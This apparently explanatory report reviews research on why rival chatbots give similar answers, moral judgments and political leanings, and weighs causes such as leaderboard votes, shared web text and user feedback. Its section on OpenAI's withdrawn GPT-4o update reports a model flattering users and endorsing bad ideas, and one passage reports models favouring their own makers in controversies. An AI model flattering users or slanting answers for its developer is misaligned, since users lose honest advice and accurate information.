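Two chatbots can have different strengths and still sound the same. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts are nearly identical.

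The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. These scores don't measure the share of words in common, but some models did repeat each other's phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81%, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of phone cases. Two Alibaba models gave the same motto for a self-help page, although this is less surprising because they come from one company.

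Whether 71% is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated prompts score between 10% and 20%. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is too low a baseline. Their example pairs an advertisement for an invented religion with an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air, two texts that would differ no matter who wrote them.

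Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They identified the ideas in answers from 43 of the original models, once with a language model that read the text and once with an algorithm that grouped the embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 using the language model and 0.72 using the algorithm. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for strong repetition.

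Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. In the original study, pairs of answers from one model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but this mostly shows that a chatbot repeats itself. Average similarity between rival models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The low end is about the level that pairs with different ideas reach, so the least similar rivals may hardly be repeating each other.

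Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted the models that had written them. The average was about 8 of the 25. The count would be 1 if every model had its own unmistakable way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if answers were so alike that the model's identity made no difference. Rival models' answers therefore overlap but are far from interchangeable.

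The evidence for the original paper's most memorable example is weaker. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and described two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the answers they obtained from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

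The figures show one dominant idea and many rare ones, not the two clusters claimed, but that is still little variety. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so chatbots are usually less repetitive than this example suggests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers to find out, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

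Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had written the replies. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human replies. They then gave these prompts to 23 open-weight models from five families and measured similarity with the same embedding program as the earlier studies.

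| Two answers being compared | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, both by models | 0.70–0.72 (medians) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 (range across pairs) | Jiang and colleagues |
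| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models wrote more alike than different people did in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Having several models from one company does not fully explain this, because the average similarity between any two model families was at least 0.717, well above the human figure. These results are the best evidence so far that rival chatbots write more alike than people do.

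The size of the difference is less certain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and length can affect similarity. Davey and colleagues showed that length does not explain why a single model's answers resemble each other, but they did not repeat that check for similarity between different models. They also did not test proprietary models, which hold most of the top places on Arena.

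A company's models still resemble one another in style. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) compared the wording of answers in public Arena battles. Models from the same company but different generations were 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more alike than the average pair, and versions of a single model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike. Neither this study nor the other studies of wording report whether models from different companies have grown more alike over time.

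### Moral judgments

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about values in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Each option represented a different value, such as security, tradition or concern for others. Ten models answered the questions, one from each of five American and five Chinese developers.

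Huang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles were almost identical, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is partly due to the number of answers collected. Most of the models answered every question under five different wordings, while each person answered about 110 questions. A profile based on so few answers contains much more chance variation, which makes people look less alike than they are. The average person's profile also correlated with the average model's at 0.99. If sensible advice in these situations usually expresses concern for others, for example, any careful adviser would have similar totals. Two models can also have the same totals while disagreeing about many individual cases.

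A smaller study by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared judgments on each of 500 short moral problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judged every problem, as did three of five human annotators. The models agreed with each other 91.2% of the time, and the annotators 88.1%. The difference is small, and many of the problems probably had an answer that most people would accept.

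The models differed from people more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Each judge, human or model, who thought an action wrong could name several of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or respect. Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles that two judges both named by the number that either of them named. The result was 0.69 for two models and 0.42 for two people. Rival chatbots may therefore explain moral judgments in similar ways even where their verdicts are hardly more uniform than people's.

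Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The models formed a tight group at the edge of the human range or beyond it. The researchers attribute this to companies training their models to be stable and controllable, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. The models did not all have the same top value. GPT-4.1's was stimulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was universalism and Claude Opus 4.6's was achievement.

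Differences between models are easier to find when a request forces a choice between two good things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 such requests and put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one, an employee asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs, so the model must choose between following the instruction and protecting the business.

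In more than 220,000 cases, at least two of the models differed significantly in how far they favoured one value over the other. In more than 70,000, most of the models differed. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to prioritise efficiency. These differences remain even though all of these companies appear on Arena.

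The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the counts do not show how often chatbots disagree in ordinary use. With 12 models there are also 66 pairs, so at least one pair is quite likely to differ. Some of the differences were between models from the same company. The study's results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' near-perfect correlations, because models can rank broad values in much the same order and still respond differently when two of those values conflict.

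### Politics and culture

Most political tests place chatbots on the left, by differing amounts. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from zero.

Grok looked more like its rivals in a different test. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models raised, put first and developed most when they wrote freely about disputed subjects. All eight, including Grok 4, came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian. How distinctive a company's model looks can therefore depend on the format of the test.

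Models that lean in the same general direction can still disagree on particular issues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 political topics. That is far more often than chance would produce, since nine coin tosses all match less than 1% of the time. But on the other 16 topics they did not all lean the same way, so a user could still get a different political answer by switching chatbots.

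National origin makes little difference. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral beliefs to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model's answers were closer to the Americans'. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was only a tenth as large as the overall lean. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, reduced the lean only a little.

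The result from the other survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, needs more caution because even the average Chinese participant's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. The models leaned further toward Americans, but part of that lean may come from the way the survey measures closeness. The World Values Survey did not have this problem, although five models refused some of its questions, so the main comparison excluded them.

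Companies also shape their models in ways that voters did not ask for. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed controversies about their own makers more favourably than other models did. It found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Users comparing two anonymous answers about cooking or code would not notice this difference, so Arena's votes give companies little reason to remove it.

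### How well each cause fits

Arena's votes plausibly explain why rival models are alike in traits that voters reward and companies can easily change, such as length and layout, but they are a poor explanation for the models' moral and political agreement. Few Arena conversations seem to concern politics, and nobody has shown which political answers its voters prefer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 line is also older than Arena, and *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political positions that models will express, placed GPT-3.5 on the left as well. But OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 after Arena opened, so the timing only suggests that Arena did not cause the lean.

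Shared web text is a better explanation for the models' similar values. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found the same left lean in every model it tested and suggests that they all learned it from similar text, much of it Western. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that changing the language of a prompt shifted models' positions more than any other method it tried, and it also points to the text the models first learned from. Shared text would also explain why Chinese models give American answers despite government rules that require them to embody socialist values.

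But shared training text cannot easily explain why chatbots are more repetitive than the people who wrote it. A model that reproduced the web faithfully would compare time to a river only about as often as people do. Davey and colleagues found that one model's answers were much more alike than answers from different people. Something after the first stage of training probably narrows the range of answers. Preference training is an obvious candidate because it makes low-scoring kinds of answers rarer. The tests' settings may also contribute, since they prevented models from choosing the least likely words.

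Prompts can undo some of this narrowing. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise. The models had evidently learned other ideas but seldom used them by default. A company could therefore make a chatbot somewhat more distinctive by changing its standing instructions, without new training.

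Shared text also does not easily explain why models change over time. *POW* found that most companies' later models were further left than their earlier ones, although the later models would also express a wider range of positions. On its scale, Meta's Llama moved from 2.0 points left of centre in its second generation to 6.4 in its fourth. The web may have changed in that time, but the companies' training methods and the amount of chatbot-written text also changed.

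Chatbots can also become alike when companies train on each other's models. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the phrases DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o share, though they did not trace where either model learned them. Some use of other companies' models is documented, such as NVIDIA's use of Meta's and Alibaba's. A developer might also use a rival's model to generate training answers or to grade its own model's answers, and its chatbot could then come to resemble the rival's without any human votes.

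This cause is hard to separate from Arena's influence, because each battle record contains two companies' answers as well as a vote. A developer that trains its model to imitate the winning answers is training it on rivals' wording as well as voters' taste. Even if training on Arena data made models more alike, the votes might not be the reason.

Firms that supply paid annotators could have a similar effect. If several AI companies hired the same firm, the same people might compare their chatbots' answers under similar instructions. That could explain why Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT give such similar moral reasons. This explanation is reasonable, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. AI companies seldom disclose who does this work or what instructions they receive, and none of the studies of model similarity measures the effect of shared annotators.

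### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Each company also learns from its own users, which can push chatbots in the same direction as Arena does. The clearest example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing whatever they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

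That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of its usual tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

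The signal OpenAI identified came from user ratings in its own app. Any company with a popular chatbot can collect the same kind of rating, so several companies could develop flattering chatbots even if they had no users in common. Zilinskas and colleagues compared French and international votes and found that two quite different groups of users produced similar rankings, which makes this more likely.

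The episode also shows a limit to this pressure. People may enjoy one flattering answer but object when the chatbot flatters them every day. OpenAI's customers could see the pattern over several days and complain, and the company had a commercial reason to listen. An Arena voter usually sees only one or two answers from an anonymous model, so they can't notice that it praises everyone. Feedback from regular customers can therefore correct flattery that short comparisons reward, but in this case it did so only after the release.

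OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that this kind of flattery can arise without a shared leaderboard. It doesn't show how much of the likeness between today's chatbots comes from user feedback, because it is a single case and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for, although some of the records are private:

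| Possible cause | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Arena votes | How similar a company's models are to its rivals' before and after it starts testing on Arena |
| Shared web text | How similar models already are before preference training |
| Training on other models' outputs | Phrases that are common in an older rival model but rare in text written before chatbots |
| Shared annotation firms | Records of which companies hired the same firm and what instructions they gave |
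| A company's own user feedback | Two copies of a model, one trained with the feedback and one without |

The second comparison is probably the easiest, because several companies publish open-weight models from both before and after preference training. If two companies' models become much more alike after that training, shared web text cannot fully explain their similarity. Researchers would need to phrase the prompts so that the earlier versions could answer them, because those models have not yet learned to behave like assistants.

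Comparing developers that test on Arena with those that don't is difficult because the two groups differ in other ways. Nearly all the largest developers test there. Those that don't are often universities or nonprofit laboratories with less money and different data. If their models were more distinctive, not testing on Arena would be only one possible reason.

Following the same company over time would be more informative. Cohere had not tested private variants before 2025, and the audit by Singh and colleagues found none from the Allen Institute for AI. Both have published open-weight models from before and after that date, so researchers could still give all of them the same prompts. If Cohere's models became more similar to Google's and Meta's after it began private testing, and the Allen Institute's did not, that would be some evidence of an effect. A single company can change many things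 in a year, so the pattern would need to recur at several companies.

If companies had been trying to raise their displayed rank, their models should have become less alike in length and layout after Arena switched to style control, but no less alike in their moral and political answers.

Some of the necessary data is already public. Arena has released answers from the summer of 2024, around the time it introduced style control, and from April to July 2025. Bakshi and colleagues measured wording and formatting in both sets, but they expressed the similarity of each pair of models relative to the other pairs in the same set, which hides any overall rise or fall. Researchers could recalculate the figures without that adjustment, leave out pairs from the same company and check that a change in users' prompts did not explain the result. They would still have to allow for the delay between training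 and release, because a model released in spring 2025 may have finished most of its training under the old rules.

Even a controlled training experiment could show only that Arena's votes can make rival models more alike, not whether they have. Outsiders would also need to know when each company began using the votes and which models it trained or chose with them.
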